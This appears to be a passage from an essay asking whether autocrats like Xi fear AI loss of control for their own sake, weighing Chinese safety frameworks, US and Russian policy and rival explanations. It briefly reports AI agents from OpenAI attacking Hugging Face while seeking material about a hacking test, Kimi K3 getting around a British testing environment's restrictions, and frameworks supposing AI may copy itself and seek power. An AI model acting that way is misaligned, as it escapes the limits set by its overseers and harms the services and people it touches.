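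These rules mainly protect rulers from citizens. A chatbot that repeats forbidden political ideas could help people organise against the Party. But a system that hides its goals might pass the review if it gave the approved answer to every political question. The rules also exempt systems that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so a company could train a dangerous model for its own use without submitting it for review.

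Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that California requires AI companies to plan for the possibility that a system escapes human control or kills many people. China's rules, he says, concentrate more on information control and data protection. On this evidence, American companies have a clearer legal duty than Chinese ones to prepare for a catastrophe that would destroy China's leaders.

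Chinese regulators have nevertheless been preparing for loss of control over AI. In September 2024, they published a safety framework which stated that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later, they published an expanded version that added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website described this principle as a way to protect human survival and development.

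A third version followed in September 2026. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?", 2026), the AI governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe welcomes the new version's attention to loss of control. The publication of that headline in China supports the view that experts there can talk about extinction fairly freely.

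The frameworks are guidance, not law, but regulators have begun to turn them into more specific instructions. In May 2026, regulators issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at detecting improper behaviour, stopping it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A Chinese diplomat said in August that the government was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

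These measures would help against an AI takeover, and regulators wrote the first framework before the alarming incidents of 2026, so they are evidence that a small-coalition government can take this danger seriously. But the agent guidelines cover how developers monitor and correct their systems, not how capable the systems may become. China's standards also allow developers to hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

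### Spending and speed

The simple model of a selfish ruler predicts how much she will spend on safety, so budgets would test it more directly than speeches. But budgets are hard to compare, because a government can count censorship software, protection against hackers and research on misaligned AI as "AI safety". The little evidence available does not suggest heavy spending. CnAISDA, the Chinese network of safety institutes, had no visible budget of its own in mid-2025. In Shanghai, Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI, and access to a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no new commitment to research on keeping AI under control.

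Chinese companies are also still working towards the sudden leap in intelligence that the regulators describe. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as an obvious idea. jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies now expect AI to match people but not far surpass them, which would make self-improvement seem less dangerous.

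China's government controls its companies closely enough that it could have told them to stop, or at least to stop announcing such plans. It may have secretly ordered some delays, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. When Anthropic called for slower development, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic. In a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) accepted that loss of control was a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

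Zhong was writing about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were apparently looking for material about a hacking test they were taking, and blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market. Chinese systems have misbehaved too. In August, Kimi K3, from Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a testing environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

If Chinese AI development did slow down, the reason could be a shortage of chips rather than caution. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. The United States had tightened its controls that week, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. It could be hard to tell whether a company had postponed a large training run out of fear or for lack of chips.

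### The United States and Russia

The American president depends on millions of voters, and his public statements have been less cautious than Xi's. Trump rejected global regulation in Shenzhen, although he has also said that superintelligence "may be too super". His officials mostly describe the danger as losing to China. Pekingnology reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders invited the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to discuss whether AI could wipe out humanity, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country "set the global standard". In November he argued that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against cyberattacks using Chinese models.

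The two presidents' words alone suggest that the small-coalition ruler is more careful, but the United States has stronger binding rules on catastrophic risk because of California's law. Selectorate theory can explain why California passed it. A state legislature answers to many voters and can give them protection that the president does not ask for, whereas no Chinese province could safely pass an AI law that the national leadership opposed. But one state's law says little about American policy as a whole, and a government that plans for a catastrophe may still be willing to risk one.

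Neither president has accepted a public limit on how capable his country's AI may become. When American companies choose to delay a model, the delay is evidence about the thinking of their executives, who know the systems better than any president and have their own reasons for caution. An order to limit AI against the companies' wishes would be evidence of a ruler's fear.

There is much less evidence about Russia. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. In December 2023, Russia was one of four countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. China abstained, and the United States was among the 152 that voted in favour.

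That vote does not show how Putin sees loss of control, since Russia was fighting a war in which drones were increasingly important. India, a democracy, also voted against the resolution. Putin's choices would reveal more if Russia led in AI. Because Russian developers trail American and Chinese ones, slowing them down would reduce the danger less, and he gives up less by supporting limits on everyone else.

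### Rival explanations for Chinese caution

China's leaders could be cautious about AI for reasons other than fear for themselves. The table shows what each explanation predicts and how well the record matches those predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits, and what does not |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Strict rules on what chatbots tell the public, freedom for work inside laboratories | Fits the binding rules, but not the frameworks on loss of control |
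| Diplomacy | Strong words at international events, little money or restraint at home | Fits Xi's speeches, but not the agent guidelines for Chinese developers |
| Catching up | Looser rules when China is behind or its economy is weak | Fits the loosening after 2022, but not the growing attention to loss of control |
| Concern for the public | Protection from harms that leaders can escape as well as from extinction | Fits data protection and the language about human survival |
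| Personal threat | Limits on dangerous work inside laboratories, and tight control of AI in the army and police | Fits the talks on military AI, but no known limit on frontier research |

Censorship explains most of the AI rules that Chinese companies have to obey. It is also a way for rulers to protect themselves, so personal danger does affect Chinese AI policy, but the danger that has shaped these rules is the familiar one of an uprising rather than an AI catastrophe.

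Xi says much of this for diplomatic reasons. He gave the Shanghai speech as China opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body based there. Alongside his warning about control, he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. Talk of shared dangers helps China present itself as a responsible power and argue for access to technology.

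The case for the catching-up explanation comes from a July 2025 paper by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which traces Chinese AI policy since 2017. The government regulated AI lightly until early 2020, while investing heavily. It then reasserted control over technology companies, and from late 2022 to early 2025 it loosened restrictions to help the economy. The paper attributes these changes mainly to economic growth and to China's confidence in its technology.

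Musk visited while the government was loosening its rules. If his warning had frightened the leadership into wanting less powerful AI, we would expect the rules to have tightened instead. But the leaders may have thought in 2023 that superintelligence was still far away, and a ruler has no reason to slow down while her country's systems are too weak to threaten her.

The attack in *Global Times* suggests that some people in Beijing think a general slowdown would preserve the American lead, although a country that is behind might be expected to welcome one because it would hold back the leader more. Fear of falling behind can therefore work against a government's fear of AI, and so far it seems to have been the stronger of the two.

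Concern for the public is the hardest explanation to separate from personal fear, because both give leaders a reason to prevent extinction. The two motives lead to different behavior when leaders can escape a harm themselves. A selfish leadership would ignore unemployment among people who could not threaten it, while one that cared about the public would help them. The official texts refer to humanity, which fits concern for the public if they are sincere. But because protecting humanity sounds better than protecting the Party, officials would probably use the same words for a danger to themselves.

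These explanations can also be true together. An official who wants to censor chatbots, one who wants to impress foreign governments and one who fears superintelligence could all support the same safety framework. As long as caution requires little sacrifice, they don't need to find out which of these motives matters most.

### Why a few countries cannot settle the question

Only a handful of governments have power over frontier AI, so a statistical test can show little about whether coalition size affects how careful they are. Even if a researcher could rank countries by carefulness, chance alone would put China above the United States half the time, and both China and Russia above it one time in three. With three autocracies and three democracies, chance would put all the autocracies above all the democracies one time in 20, which barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance.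 The real countries do not divide nearly that clearly.

The countries also differ in many ways besides coalition size. The United States has the strongest public AI models and controls the supply of the best chips, China is trying to catch up, and Russia is far behind. Trump is 80, Xi is 73 and Putin is 74, so Trump may have the fewest years of life left to lose. With only three countries to compare, any of these differences could explain a difference in policy. The governments also react to one another, so American and Chinese decisions are not independent evidence.

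Collecting more years of data would not help much. Coalition size changes slowly, so Goemans's objection to counting the same countries every year applies here too. Most of the relevant AI policy has been made since 2022, and AI has become so much more capable in that time that leaders may have changed their minds for that reason alone.

A single observation can be more informative than statistics if it is much more likely under the personal-threat account than under its rivals. Suppose Xi was 90 percent likely to warn about loss of control of AI in his Shanghai speech if he feared for himself, and 80 percent likely if he was only practising diplomacy. Someone who thought the two motives equally probable should raise their confidence that he feared for himself from 50 percent to 53 percent. Now suppose it emerged that he had secretly halted China's most advanced AI project, which was 10 percent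 likely if he feared for himself and 1 percent likely if he was only practising diplomacy. That alone should raise the same person's confidence from 50 percent to 91 percent.

A halt to AI development in China would be most convincing as evidence that its leaders feared for themselves if it was expensive, no foreign government knew about it, and China was ahead at the time. Secrecy would rule out diplomacy as the motive, and a Chinese lead would make a shortage of chips an unlikely cause. The leaders might still have acted out of concern for the public, but that would be less likely if they did little about AI harms that could not reach them.

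Another sign that leaders feared AI for their own sake would be which systems their government controlled most strictly. Such leaders should worry most about AI that runs weapons, watches their own communications or advises them on whom to trust. They should test these systems more thoroughly than a chatbot for the public, and inspect powerful models before developers finish training them. Leaders who gave AI control of their guards after brief testing would probably be more afraid of their generals than of AI.

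Timing could also help show what motivates a ruler. If the motive is personal fear, she should be more cautious after she has settled a struggle for power and less cautious when she is ill or expects a coup. If it is diplomacy, warnings should cluster around summits, and if it is catching up, they should follow the economy. Outsiders often learn of a ruler's illness or a plot only years later, so this test is easier for historians than for anyone deciding now whether to trust an agreement.

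Private records would be the best evidence. If minutes showed that Chinese leaders had discussed losing power to their own AI and then approved a limit on it that required sacrifice, that would support the personal-threat account much more strongly than any speech about the risk to humanity. But such records can take decades to come out. Outsiders didn't learn that Brezhnev's hand trembled during the exercise until 20 years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.
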